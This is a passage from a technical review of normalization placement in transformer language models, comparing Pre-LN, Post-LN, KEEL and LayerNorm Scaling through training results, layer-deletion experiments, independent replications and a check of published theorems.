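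Steadier training is a likelier source. Under Pre-LN, the gradient for the last weight matrix of an MLP grows in proportion to the MLP's internal activations, so a few very large activations can produce a very large update. Kim and colleagues proved that output normalization bounds this gradient by

4γ√d · ‖h‖ / ‖a‖

where h is the vector of internal activations, a is the MLP's output before normalization and γ is the gain. Larger activations normally make a larger too, so the ratio stays under control.

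Kim and colleagues trained every design five times from different random starting points. They trained both Pre-LN and Peri-LN at the learning rate that worked best for Pre-LN. Two of the five Pre-LN runs diverged at 400 million parameters and three at 3.2 billion, while no Peri-LN run did. The averages exclude the diverged runs, but instability may also have hurt some of the others. At 400 million parameters, the three remaining Pre-LN runs averaged 51.3, 48.6 and 49.2 on five benchmarks, so the best nearly matched the Peri-LN average of 51.6. Comparing only the best run favors Pre-LN, but the spread suggests that much of the difference comes from how often training goes wrong.

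Li and colleagues tested Sandwich-LN at 250 million parameters, where it lowered perplexity only from 23.39 to 23.26, while Mix-LN reached 22.33. Their Pre-LN model trained without diverging, so there may have been little instability for output normalization to correct.

### KEEL

Chen and Wei returned to Post-LN and tried to repair its gradients directly. Their design, KEEL, multiplies the stream by the number of sublayers, L, before adding a sublayer's output. It also normalizes the input of each sublayer:

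x ← LN( L·x + F(LN(x)) )

Each normalization in Post-LN shrinks the gradient by a factor of 1/√2, as calculated earlier. In KEEL, the factor is L/√(L² + 1), which is close enough to 1 that the product over all L sublayers also approaches 1 as the network gets deeper. In the stress test, KEEL tolerated a learning rate about a third higher than Pre-LN did.

KEEL also performed better than Pre-LN. Chen and Wei trained both designs with 512 sublayers (256 ordinary layers) and 3 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens, then tested them on 14 benchmarks. At a learning rate of 0.0015, KEEL averaged 50.5 and Pre-LN 49.5. At 0.006, the best of the three rates for both designs, KEEL averaged 55.5 and Pre-LN 52.3. Part of KEEL's advantage therefore comes from making better use of higher learning rates.

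The training-shortfall explanation predicts that KEEL's advantage over Pre-LN grows with depth, because a deeper Pre-LN model would waste more layers. The advantage was 1.7 points with 64 sublayers, 1.2 with 128, 3.8 with 512 and 3.0 with 1,024. It was larger in the two deeper pairs, but it didn't rise steadily. Chen and Wei also trained the deepest pair at different learning rates, because Pre-LN became unstable at KEEL's rate.

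In a longer run on a trillion tokens, again with 512 sublayers, KEEL scored 60.9 on GSM8K against 51.0 for Pre-LN. The gap in the average over all 14 tests was smaller, 62.5 against 58.7. Mathematics improved most, which would fit a network that can carry out more sequential steps, but KEEL again had a higher learning rate.

KEEL is some evidence against the claim that closeness to the identity makes a layer useless. Suppose again that each sublayer's output is as large as its normalized input. KEEL omits the factor L from its first layer, but in a network with 512 sublayers, every later output starts at about 1/512 of the stream's length. In the corresponding Pre-LN network, even the last output starts at about 1/√512, which is about 23 times as large. Every KEEL layer after the first therefore starts closer to the identity than any Pre-LN layer, yet the trained KEEL network performs better.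 However, training may enlarge the outputs, and the even spread of KEEL's small contributions across the network could matter more than their size.

### A removal result that goes the other way

Chen and Wei also deleted single layers from a Pre-LN model and a KEEL model, trained on the same 250 billion tokens, and measured the rise in perplexity on web text. Deleting one of the first few layers raised perplexity above 10,000. Among the remaining layers, deleting a deeper one raised perplexity more in both models. They found the same pattern in two released 80-layer Pre-LN models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and concluded that the shallower layers are more redundant and the deeper ones increasingly important.

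Most earlier removal experiments found the reverse. The choice of test may explain part of the difference, because perplexity is more sensitive than a multiple-choice score. Csordás and colleagues likewise found that skipping a late layer in Llama 3.1 70B changes the output probabilities about as much as skipping an early one.

The test can't be the whole explanation, because Men and colleagues also used perplexity when they deleted single layers from Llama 2 models, and they found the shallower layers more important than the deeper ones. Chen and Wei tested newer models, and the released pair is much larger than the 7-billion-parameter model that Men and colleagues used for most of their layer-by-layer tests, but no experiment has isolated the effect of either difference.

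Compared with Pre-LN, KEEL made deleting layers more harmful, but mainly in the shallow part of the network. Chen and Wei take this to mean that KEEL uses more of its depth. The location of the effect is also surprising, because if Pre-LN wastes its deep layers, we would expect KEEL to improve mainly those.

### Adding layers during training

In the experiments above, every layer trains from the start. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs*, tested whether the best placement of normalization changes when a network grows during training. They trained nine-layer models to imitate Qwen3-8B, either all at once or in three phases. The phased version begins with three layers and adds three more at the start of each later phase. The new layers start with random weights, whereas some methods grow Pre-LN models by copying trained middle layers.

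| Training | Pre-LN loss | Post-LN loss |
|---|---|---|
| All layers at once | 2.7603 | 2.7607 |
| Growing in three phases | 2.7658 | 2.7330 |

When all layers trained together, the placement of layer normalization made no difference. When the network grew in stages, Post-LN reached a perplexity about 3% lower than Pre-LN. Growth took three passes through the same 3.1 billion tokens, with the early passes using only part of the network, so it needed about twice the computation in the layers being trained. Growing the Pre-LN model made it slightly worse. Ren and colleagues also trained a Post-LN model all at once with matched computation, and it was still worse than the grown one, so extra computation does not explain the result.

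They suggest that the cause is the size of the stream a new block receives. This size is standard under Post-LN, but under Pre-LN it had drifted during the earlier phases, especially at certain structural tokens. When they examined the final block of the grown Pre-LN model on one batch of text, it was nearly an identity mapping.

This resembles the mechanism in the training-shortfall explanation more closely than ordinary training does, because the stream is already large when the new layers begin to learn. The same mechanism evidently did no measurable harm when all nine layers started training together. But nine layers are few, and the main results come from a single random starting point, with a difference of 0.03 in loss. In a much deeper network, the stream might already be large when the last layers begin to learn, even if all the layers train together.

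### What deleting a Post-LN layer removes

Removal tests don't compare the two designs quite fairly. Under Pre-LN, the normalizations inside a deleted layer affect only that layer's own sublayers, because the residual stream bypasses them. The final normalization before the prediction stays in place.

Post-LN normalizes the residual stream itself, and each normalization has a learned gain for every entry. Deleting a layer removes two of these normalizations. The next layer then receives a stream scaled by the gains of the layer before the deleted one, although it was trained on a stream scaled by the deleted layer's gains. Deletion can therefore hurt the network's performance even if the deleted attention and MLP sublayers added almost nothing.

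Deleting layers from a Post-LN model also deletes normalizations that later steps depend on, and this problem is worst at the end of the network. The Post-LN models that Ren and colleagues trained have no separate final normalization, because the last layer already provides one. Deleting the last block of three layers removes six normalizations, including the one whose output the prediction step was trained to use. Deleting the same block from the Pre-LN model leaves its final normalization intact. A larger loss from removing a Post-LN block is therefore not clean evidence that the block contributed more to the model's predictions.

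The same concern applies to the 130-million-parameter pair, where the last three Post-LN layers were the critical ones. Removing normalizations can't explain the whole pattern, since deleting an early Post-LN layer did little harm even though it also removed two of them. A fairer test would set the sublayers' outputs to zero and keep the normalizations.

Layers were also harder to remove from a SiameseNorm network than from a Pre-LN network. Ren and colleagues describe SiameseNorm as two coupled streams, one similar to Pre-LN and one similar to Post-LN, that pass through shared sublayers. Deleting a layer may take a normalization away from the Post-LN-like stream, so some of the extra damage could again come from the missing normalization.

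## LayerNorm Scaling and its authors' results

Mix-LN is meant to strengthen deep layers by normalizing part of the residual stream, but it diverged in larger models. Sun and colleagues then proposed LayerNorm Scaling (LNS), which keeps the residual stream and the position of the normalization as they are in Pre-LN. LNS scales down the normalized input of each layer, and does so more strongly in deeper layers.

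### The method

In layer l, LNS multiplies the output of the normalization by 1/√l:

LNSₗ(x) = LN(x) / √l

Both sublayers of a layer use the same factor, so the whole network runs like this:

```
for l = 1 to L:
    x ← x + Attention( LN(x) / √l )
    x ← x + MLP( LN(x) / √l )
predict the next token from LN(x)
```

The first layer is unchanged, and the factor falls to 0.5 at layer 4, 0.29 at layer 12 and 0.18 at layer 32. LNS adds no parameters and has no settings to tune, though Sun and colleagues recommend removing scaled initialization before using it.

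LayerNorm Scaling is meant to slow the growth of the residual stream's norm. Smaller inputs to the sublayers produce smaller outputs, which add up to a stream with a smaller norm. According to the training-shortfall explanation, late layers are weak because this norm is large, so reducing it should make them more effective.

A Pre-LN network and an LNS network can represent the same functions, because the normalization already has a learned gain γ, and a gain √l times as large would cancel the LNS factor exactly. Any difference between the two must therefore come from where training starts and how it proceeds.

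### Results on language models

Sun and colleagues trained LLaMA-style models with the settings of the Mix-LN experiments and compared perplexity:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Pre-LN | LNS | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 25.76 | 3.6% |
| 250 million | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.35 | 7.2% |
| 350 million | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | 18.20 | 7.0% |
| 1 billion | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 | 7.7% |

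At 250 million parameters, the improvement is about three times as large as Mix-LN's. LNS also trained stably at every size, while DeepNorm, a Post-LN variant for very deep networks, diverged at 350 million parameters and above.

The group then switched to the Allen Institute's OLMo training code and trained models of five sizes, from 60 million to 7 billion parameters, on 20 billion tokens each. LNS had the lower loss at every size. At 7 billion parameters, it reduced the final loss from 2.69 to 2.50, a 17% drop in perplexity, from about 14.7 to 12.2. This is the largest improvement in the paper, but the run used only about three tokens per parameter, compared with almost 300 for Llama-2-7B, so it can't show whether the advantage would last through full training. LNS also reduced perplexity from 20.62 to 19.57 in a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, trained on 6 billion tokens.

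LNS mostly kept its advantage after fine-tuning on a collection of commonsense questions. For the 250-million-parameter models, LNS raised the average over seven tests from 36.9 to 43.1, but nearly half of that increase came from BoolQ, where a change in the default answer may again explain much of the rise. The one-billion-parameter results are easier to interpret. The average rose from 43.0 to 44.9, and LNS did better on six of the seven tests, including ARC-Easy (45.7 to 48.9) and HellaSwag (31.0 to 33.9).

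All methods in the main comparison used the same learning rate at each model size. This keeps the comparison simple, but LNS could outperform Pre-LN because the shared rate happens to suit it better. This possibility deserves more attention than usual because LNS changes how far each layer moves in a training step, as the section on mechanisms below explains.

### Changes inside the network

In the 12-layer model with 130 million parameters, LNS kept the variance of the stream at the last layer to about 25, compared with 175 under Pre-LN. LNS therefore limits the stream's variance as its designers intended, though some reduction is expected from adding smaller outputs. In the earlier worked example, the variance after twelve layers is 13, but it would be only 4.1 if layer l's output had variance 1/l. The smaller variance doesn't show that late layers contribute more to the stream, because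 their outputs have become smaller too.

Sun and colleagues tested whether deep layers contribute more under LNS by deleting layers one at a time and measuring accuracy on ARC-Easy. The losses were spread more evenly across layers under LNS, and deleting a deep layer reduced accuracy more than it did under Pre-LN. The intact LNS model also predicts better, so the larger losses are less likely to be due to greater fragility alone. But ARC-Easy is as insensitive a test here as it was for the earlier pair of 130-million-parameter models.

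The angular distances are harder to accept as reported. Sun and colleagues state that most layers in the LNS model are more than 0.6 from adjacent layers, while the distances under Pre-LN are much lower and shrink with depth. A distance of 0.6 is an angle of 108 degrees. To turn the stream that far, a layer has to add a vector longer than the stream itself, pointing mostly against it, and most layers would have to do this one after another. The plotted values may have been rescaled. Layers may still turn the stream more under LNS than under Pre-LN, but the numbers can't be compared with the angular distances in other studies.

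### How much does scaled initialization already achieve?

Plain Pre-LN is a weak baseline, because many training recipes already make the outputs of deep networks smaller in some way. Sun and colleagues tested four of these methods:

- Scaled initialization divides the initial weights of the MLP by √(2L), where L is the number of layers, so every layer gets the same reduction.
- Depth-scaled initialization divides the initial weights by √(2l), where l is the layer's own index, so later layers start smaller.
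- SkipInit multiplies each sublayer's output by a single learned number that starts at 1/√L.
- LayerScale multiplies each entry of a sublayer's output by its own learned number, which starts near zero.

| Change to Pre-LN | Perplexity, 130 million | Perplexity, 250 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.73 | 21.92 |
| LayerScale | 27.93 | 23.45 |
| SkipInit | 27.41 | 22.29 |
| Depth-scaled initialization | 26.95 | 21.50 |
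| Scaled initialization | 26.04 | 20.98 |
| LNS | 25.76 | 20.35 |
| LNS and scaled initialization | 25.80 | 20.79 |

Scaled initialization achieves 71% of the LNS improvement in perplexity at 130 million parameters and 60% at 250 million. Compared with scaled initialization, LNS lowers perplexity by 1.1% in the smaller model (26.04 to 25.76) and 3.0% in the larger one. Both reductions are far smaller than the headline figures for the same models.

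The same group measured the variance of the residual stream under scaled initialization and found that it grew much as it did under plain Pre-LN. At this size, a network can therefore get most of the improvement in perplexity without any control over the variance later in training. This is a serious problem for the claim that LNS works *because* it holds the variance down. Variance control may account for the rest of the improvement, or for an effect that only matters in deeper networks.

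Combining the two methods gives no further improvement. The combination practically ties with LNS alone at 130 million parameters and is worse by 0.44 at 250 million. The two methods seem to provide the same benefit, and combining them seems to make the late outputs too small. If they solved different problems, we would expect their benefits to add up at least partly.

LNS had a larger advantage at one billion parameters. Sun and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on 20 billion tokens and got a perplexity of 17.28 with LNS and 19.30 with OLMo's own initialization, a reduction of about 10%. They call OLMo's method scaled initialization, but they describe it as shrinking the output weights of each layer l by a factor of √(2l). This is the depth-scaled version, which did worse than the uniform version in both smaller models and slightly worse than plain Pre-LN in one of them. The one-billion-parameter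 comparison therefore uses the weaker of the two baselines, and a run against uniform scaling at that size would be a better test.

The two methods with learned multipliers did worse than plain Pre-LN, even though they also start with small outputs, which training can then adjust. They act on a sublayer's output, whereas LNS acts on its input, and this difference also matters in other experiments.

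### Where the factor goes, and how noisy the runs are

Sun and colleagues also tried the factor 1/√l in other places in the 130-million-parameter model:

| Position of the factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No factor (Pre-LN) | 26.73 |
| Before the normalization | 26.97 |
| After the normalization (LNS) | 25.76 |
| After both sublayers | 26.53 |
| After attention only | 26.89 |
| After the MLP only | 26.43 |
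| After the addition to the stream | 1358.11 |

The factor in the second row should have no effect, because normalization removes the length of its input. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, but its effect is normally negligible.) Perplexity still rose by 0.24, most likely because of ordinary variation between runs, which can come from random starting weights or hardware rounding.

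One such pair gives only a rough idea of the noise, and the paper reports no repeated runs for these comparisons. But 0.24 is nearly as large as the 0.28 advantage of LNS over scaled initialization at this size, and larger than the 0.20 improvement from scaling both sublayers' outputs. The 0.97 improvement over plain Pre-LN is about four times 0.24 and is probably real, as are the improvements of 1.3 to 1.6 in the bigger models.

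In the last row, the factor multiplies the entire stream, including everything earlier layers added. After twelve layers, the token's initial vector has been divided by √(1 · 2 · … · 12), which is about 22,000. Gradients on the direct route back to the first layers shrink by the same factor, so it isn't surprising that the model failed to train.

The scaling factor worked best in a different position for image classification. Sun and colleagues trained ViT-S, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet-1K, and removed its usual LayerScale from every version so that it wouldn't interfere. Accuracy was 67.91% without any scaling, 66.43% with the factor after the normalization, where LNS puts it in language models, and 68.75% with the factor after the attention and MLP sublayers.

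Scaling at either position shrinks the outputs of late layers and should slow the growth of the residual stream. In the classifier, scaling the outputs reduced the variance in deep layers from over 3,000 to below 150. So variance control can't by itself explain why one position helps language models and hurts image classifiers. Sun and colleagues leave this question for future work.

A removal experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, adds to the doubt. Deleting single layers from its language part reproduced the usual pattern of removable deep layers, while deleting them from its image encoder did similar harm at every depth. The group takes this as a sign that the curse of depth may not apply to image encoders. But vision transformers normally use Pre-LN as well, and the residual stream grew far more in ViT-S than in the small language model. If a growing stream were enough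 to make deep layers removable, image encoders should have removable deep layers too.

### The puzzle at initialization

*IMU-1*, a 2026 report on training a small language model with LNS, gives the usual explanation that LNS works by rebalancing the layers so that deeper ones can have a proportional effect on the output. But in an untrained network, the arithmetic gives the opposite result.

Take the earlier worked example and suppose that a layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input. Under LNS, layer l then adds an output of variance 1/l, and the stream entering it has variance

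1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(l−1))

This sum grows only logarithmically. It reaches about 5.0 at layer 32, compared with 32 under Pre-LN. But the output of layer 32 has also become smaller, with a standard deviation of 0.18 where it was 1. Dividing each output by the length of the stream gives:

| Layer | Output relative to stream, Pre-LN | Output relative to stream, LNS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
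| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

LNS reduces the relative contribution of every layer after the first. It also makes the stream shorter, but not by enough to make up for the smaller outputs. Layers 17 to 32 together produce 13% of the final vector's variance under LNS, compared with 48% under Pre-LN, and they turn the stream by about 21 degrees instead of 44.

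Under Pre-LN, the derivative of a sublayer is roughly I + J_F/σ. LNS also divides the second term by √l, which gives I + J_F/(√l · σ). This term is larger than under Pre-LN only if LNS shrinks σ by more than a factor of √l, and in the untrained network it shrinks σ by much less than that.

If anything, this model is too favorable to LNS. The LLaMA-style networks of Sun and colleagues use an MLP called SwiGLU, which computes two linear functions of its input, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the results. Both factors depend on the input, so dividing the input by √l divides the MLP's output by roughly l. At layer 32, the output would be about 1/32 of its original size.

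The late layers of an untrained LNS network are closer to the identity than those of an untrained Pre-LN network. If LNS makes deep layers more useful, the benefit must therefore develop during training.

Even the variances measured after training don't fully resolve this. At the last layer of the 12-layer model, σ is about √175 = 13.2 under Pre-LN and √25 = 5 under LNS, but the extra division by √12 raises the effective σ under LNS to 17.3. With the same J_F in both networks, the last layer would therefore still be closer to the identity under LNS. For it to be farther from the identity, J_F would have to be at least 30% larger under LNS, which means that training must have made the layer respond more strongly to its input. That is possible, but the shorter stream would then be only part of the explanation.

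### A check of the theorems

Sun and colleagues support LNS with a bound of the same type as their Theorem 3.3. The check here puts numbers into the formulas as printed and does not come from a published critique.

Their Lemma 4.1 covers the growth of the variance under LNS. Writing v_k for the variance σ_k² and leaving out the hidden constants, it amounts to the rule

v_{k+1} = v_k + √(v_k / k)

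If the variance starts at 1, this rule makes it exactly l at layer l. The lemma's bounds range from linear to slightly less than quadratic growth, but its rule produces linear growth, which Sun and colleagues also describe as the desirable rate.

Theorem 4.2 then bounds the norm of the whole network's Jacobian:

‖∂y_L/∂x₁‖ ≤ product over layers of (1 + A/(l·σ_l) + B/(l²·σ_l²))

For linear variance, the theorem gives this bound as Θ(L), which means that it grows in proportion to depth. But if σ_l² = l, then σ_l = √l and each factor is

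1 + A/l^1.5 + B/l³

The sum of 1/l^1.5 over all l is finite, about 2.6, so the product stays below a fixed constant no matter how many layers the network has. With A = 1 and B = 0, it never exceeds 9.2. If the variance grows faster than linearly, the terms shrink faster and the product also converges. The theorem's result for that case is ω(1), meaning growth beyond any constant, but the exponent in the last line of the proof approaches a constant.

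Sun and colleagues interpreted the bounded product in Theorem 3.3 as a sign that deep layers behave almost like identity maps, and *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) repeats the inference. By the same criterion, LNS should produce more identity-like layers than a Pre-LN network with linear variance, whose bound keeps growing, but the published conclusion is that fewer layers act as identity maps under LNS.

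The trouble seems to start where the proof introduces the factor 1/√l and then, without explanation, writes it as 1/l on the next line. With 1/√l, each factor in the product would be about 1 + A/l, and the product would grow like L^A. That agrees with the printed Θ(L) if A is 1. But the Pre-LN bound, corrected in the same way, grows much faster, roughly like exp(2A√L). LNS would therefore still have the smaller bound and, by this criterion, more identity-like layers.

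The theoretical explanation for LNS fails in the same direction as the calculation for untrained networks, but this doesn't count against LNS in practice. The criterion was unreliable because a bound on the whole product reveals little about individual layers, as the rotation example showed. A growing upper bound also doesn't prove that the quantity it bounds grows.

Theorem 4.3 is supposed to show that LNS reduces spikes in the training loss by limiting the gradient of the attention weights. The bound in the main text contains the scaling factors, but the final bound in the appendix omits them, so it is a bound for ordinary Pre-LN.

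### What might LNS do during training?

One possible answer involves the optimizer. *Don't be lazy* (2025), a study of how to train deep transformers, approximates Adam's step as depending mainly on the sign of the gradient. Under this approximation, every weight moves by about the learning rate, whether its gradient is large or small.

LNS divides the normalized input to a sublayer's first weight matrix by √l. This also divides the matrix's gradient by √l, but Adam cancels that reduction, so the weights move as far as they would without LNS. Because the weights multiply a smaller input, each update changes the matrix's output only 1/√l as much. With plain gradient descent, the weight update would also shrink by a factor of √l, so the output would change 1/l as much.

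*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) points out that a standard normalization has no fixed multiplier, so the learning rate alone determines how fast the learned gain changes the output. LNS adds a multiplier, which lowers the gain's effective learning rate in later layers.

The final normalization complicates this because it enlarges every change when the stream vector is short. In the 32-layer example, the final stream vector is 2.6 times shorter under LNS than under Pre-LN, so a step of a given size in layer 1 moves the normalized output 2.6 times as much. A step of that size in layer 32 moves it only 45% as much. Early in training, layers up to about layer 6 therefore learn faster under LNS than under Pre-LN, and later layers learn more slowly.

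Two observations fit this account. In the 7-billion-parameter run, LNS started slightly behind Pre-LN and later overtook it, as often happens with lower learning rates. Kapl and colleagues, who tested LNS independently, found that it concentrated computation in earlier layers and did not increase the use of later ones. If the account is right, LNS could improve a model without making its deep layers more useful, and part of its advantage could disappear once each method is trained at its own best learning rate. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which chose the rate separately for each method, reports that LNS gets worse in networks of more than 96 layers.

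Smaller steps may also stop late outputs from growing too large. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) notes that a layer needs an output about as long as the stream to overwrite what is there. After L layers with outputs of length 1, the stream has a length of about √L, so the next layer needs an output about that long. Training can therefore favor a larger output from each layer than from the one before, which makes the stream longer still. The paper suggests that the learned gains drive this growth, since weight decay limits the other weights. Under LNS, a gain in layer 12 has to grow about 3.5 times as much to have the same effect, which slows the growth but doesn't prevent it. At a learning rate of 0.001, Adam could raise a gain by as much as 10 in 10,000 training steps, more than enough to cancel the factor of 3.5. Measuring the gains in a trained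 LNS model would show how much of that factor training does cancel.

This would explain why LNS keeps the variance low throughout training and scaled initialization doesn't, because weights that only start small can still grow at full speed. Even so, scaled initialization achieved most of the improvement in perplexity.

The last candidate is specific to attention. Queries and keys are both linear functions of the normalized input, so LNS shrinks each by a factor of √l and their dot products by a factor of l. *Beneath the Surface*, a blog post from the company Ceramic (Han, Costello and Costello, 2025), compared five versions of a 2-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In the later layers of the ordinary model, the attention scores grew so large that the softmax put nearly all its weight on a single position. LNS limited the scores' growth and improved the loss.

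Smaller initial weights for the queries, keys, values and MLP inputs worked even better. This is evidence against the optimizer account, because such weights make the early outputs small without slowing their change. Han and colleagues then normalized the queries and keys directly (QK normalization). With this change, three versions of the model (ordinary, smaller input weights and smaller output weights) ended with almost the same loss, and the group concluded that LNS is an indirect way to normalize queries and keys. However, they did not include LNS among the three versions, and the post gives no loss figures.

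The attention account fits the experiments on where to apply the scaling. Scaling a sublayer's output doesn't change its attention scores, and in the small language model it gave only about a fifth of the improvement from LNS, which is within the apparent noise. In the image classifier, scaling the normalized input lowered accuracy, which fits the account less well unless large attention scores are less of a problem there. If the account is right, LNS should help little in models that already use QK normalization, regardless of how fast their residual stream grows.

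## Independent tests of LayerNorm Scaling

Sun and colleagues trained their LNS models on at most 20 billion tokens. Kapl and colleagues trained on 200 and 400 billion tokens and found that LNS barely changed the prediction loss. It also reduced the late layers' share of the computation, which it was meant to increase. Yet other groups have found clear improvements from LNS in shorter runs, so its value seems to depend on how the network is trained.

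### Four ways to train the same model

Kapl and colleagues used two Pre-LN designs from SmolLM, a family of small open models. One has 360 million parameters and 32 layers, and the other has 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers. The group trained each design from scratch in four versions: an ordinary baseline, one with LNS, and two that add layers during training, using either the existing method MIDAS or the group's own variant of it, LIDAS.

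Both growing methods begin with a four-layer network. At the end of each stage, they copy four layers from the middle of the network and insert the copies there, together with the optimizer's running averages for those layers. The copies start out identical to the originals and diverge as training continues. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reaches 24 layers after five insertions and trains at full depth for the last 39% of steps. Growing takes about 23% less computation than ordinary training because the early stages train fewer layers.

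The two methods differ in which layers they copy. When a network with layers 1 to 8 grows to twelve, the order of the layers becomes:

```
MIDAS:  1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 | 5 6 7 8
LIDAS:  1 2 3 4 5 6 | 3 4 5 6 | 7 8
```

MIDAS divides the network into blocks of four layers and copies the block just before the midpoint. LIDAS copies the four layers around the exact middle. With an odd number of blocks, the two methods copy the same layers.

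The table gives the loss on held-out text and the average scores on two kinds of reasoning test. The word problems are short school mathematics questions. The "reasoning primitives" are synthetic tasks, such as finding the value of o in a list of assignments that includes o=23 and k=3.

| Model | Version | Loss | Word problems | Primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million | Baseline | 2.18 | 3.69 | 30.06 |
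| | LNS | 2.16 | 2.89 | 31.38 |
| | MIDAS | 2.18 | 4.39 | 28.18 |
| | LIDAS | 2.16 | 4.36 | 31.20 |
| 1.7 billion | Baseline | 1.96 | 13.75 | 34.84 |
| | LNS | 1.97 | 11.00 | 44.38 |
| | MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.07 | 40.88 |
| | LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.59 | 47.34 |

LNS lowered perplexity by about 2% relative to the baseline in the smaller model and raised it by 1% in the larger one. Sun and colleagues had reported a reduction of 7.7% at one billion parameters. When Kapl and colleagues retrained the small baseline and the small grown models from a different random start, the losses matched the original losses to two decimal places. The 2% improvement may therefore be real, though they did not repeat the LNS run.

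The reasoning results are mixed. In the larger model, LNS did worse than the baseline on five of the six sets of word problems, and it still trailed after extra training on mathematical web pages (17.84 against 23.28). On the primitives, it beat both the baseline and MIDAS. Kapl and colleagues describe the improvements from LNS as minor and fading with size, but its lead over the baseline on the primitives grew from 1.3 points to 9.5. These tasks are noisy, however. MIDAS and LIDAS each scored about six points higher in the second run of the 360-million-parameter models than in the first, so a 9.5-point lead in a single run is only suggestive.

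### Which layers the models use

Kapl and colleagues measured the use of depth in three ways. The first was a version of the depth score that weights each layer by its effect on the predictions for future tokens, instead of its effect on later layers. For the other two, they used the tuned lens to read out a provisional prediction after every layer. They counted how many of its five most likely tokens were also in the final prediction's top five on 20 GSM8K prompts, and they measured its accuracy on one of the assignment tasks.

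By all three measures and at both sizes, LNS networks used their late layers *less* than the baseline did. The depth score was lower, the provisional predictions matched the final ones earlier, and accuracy levelled off sooner. Skipping a late layer also disturbed later computations less. These results agree in direction with the earlier arithmetic for untrained LNS networks, so training evidently did not reverse the effect.

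The grown models used their late layers more. At 1.7 billion parameters, both had higher depth scores than the baseline, most clearly on mathematics, and their accuracy on the assignment task kept rising until the last layer. The results were less consistent at 360 million parameters. On MQuAKE, the dataset of linked facts, only MIDAS had a higher depth score than the baseline.

The grown models are ordinary Pre-LN networks that use their late layers more, so Pre-LN doesn't force those layers to be idle. However, the greater use did not lower the loss. LIDAS matched the baseline at 1.96, and MIDAS was slightly worse. Both reached these losses with 23% less computation and solved more word problems. Still, under the training-shortfall explanation, using idle layers should improve prediction, and here the improvement was mostly limited to reasoning.

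Growth also gave the networks a repeating structure. Kapl and colleagues could swap neighbouring four-layer blocks in the middle of a grown model with fairly little harm, but the same swap damaged the baseline much more. Reversing the order of four layers hurt the grown models far more than swapping blocks did. Within each middle block, the attention sublayer's relative contribution rises from the first layer to the last, then drops at the start of the next block. The group compares this pattern to a loop that applies the same few layers several times.

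The late layers may also be stronger because the final layers of a grown model started in a four-layer network, where they had few other layers to rely on. Growing the model then added new layers before them. Ren and colleagues instead grew their Pre-LN model with randomly initialized layers, and its final block ended up close to an identity mapping. Nobody has tested whether this difference in method explains the difference in results.

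Growing also increased the use of depth in networks with LNS, so the scaling factor does not make the shift towards early layers inevitable. At 1.7 billion parameters, LNS with LIDAS scored 17.32 on the word problems, compared with 11.00 for LNS alone.

### Why the results differ from the original ones

Kapl and colleagues suggest that LNS loses its effect at larger scales. Parameter count can't be the whole reason, because in *LayerRoPE*, LNS lowered the loss of a 32-layer model with 6.7 billion parameters from 2.545 to 2.464. This 7.8% reduction in perplexity is about half of what Sun and colleagues found at 7 billion parameters. *LayerRoPE* proposes a rival method, so a bias in favor of LNS is unlikely. But the model was trained on only 11.7 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

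Training length is a more plausible reason. Kapl and colleagues trained their models on about 560 and 235 tokens per parameter, while Sun and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on 20. An early advantage for LNS could disappear over the longer runs. But Sun and colleagues trained their smallest OLMo model, with 60 million parameters, on more than 300 tokens per parameter, and LNS still had the lower loss.

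*LayerRoPE* tests both training length and learning rate in a second set of runs. These models have up to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 80 tokens per parameter, or 107 billion tokens for the largest. Each method had its own learning rate, found by search at the smaller sizes and by extrapolation at the largest. The table gives perplexity on Lambada, where the model predicts the last word of a passage.

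| Parameters | Learning rate, Pre-LN | Learning rate, LNS | Lambada perplexity, Pre-LN | Lambada perplexity, LNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134 million | 0.008 | 0.016 | 110.5 | 93.8 |
| 554 million | 0.004 | 0.008 | 34.7 | 26.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.002 | 0.008 | 21.0 | 16.7 |

LNS thus kept an advantage when models were trained on more than five times as many tokens as Sun and colleagues used, with a learning rate chosen for each method. At 1.3 billion parameters, it also raised the average score on seven tests from 48.0 to 50.9. At 554 million, the average fell slightly, from 46.0 to 45.6, because the BoolQ score dropped 11 points.

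The best learning rate for LNS was the same as for Pre-LN at 58 million parameters and twice as high at the next three sizes. The Mix-LN experiments, whose settings Sun and colleagues reused, had rates of 0.001 or less, which is below the best rates for Pre-LN in this search and further below those for LNS. If the best rates were similar in those shorter runs, the shared rate probably put LNS at a disadvantage, contrary to the earlier suspicion that it had favored LNS.

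The same could have happened at 1.7 billion parameters in the study by Kapl and colleagues, where LNS did slightly worse with a learning rate of 0.0005. At 360 million parameters, it did slightly better with a learning rate of 0.003. But the best learning rate depends on batch size and schedule, and their batches were much larger, so the rates in the two studies can't be compared directly.

The two studies' baselines also differed in stability. Kapl and colleagues used weight decay and gradient clipping, which caps unusually large gradients. The *LayerRoPE* language-model comparisons with LNS used neither. In a separate learning-rate search at 1.3 billion parameters with a short warm-up, the *LayerRoPE* paper's Pre-LN model trained stably only at rates up to 0.0005. If LNS helps partly by stabilizing training, it would help less when training is already stable.

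Initialization alone could explain why the SmolLM runs with and without LayerNorm Scaling (LNS) nearly tied. Kapl and colleagues do not state which initialization they used. In the two smaller models of Sun and colleagues, adding LNS to scaled initialization lowered perplexity by only 0.9%. If the SmolLM runs also used scaled initialization, those results would lead us to expect a difference of about 1%.

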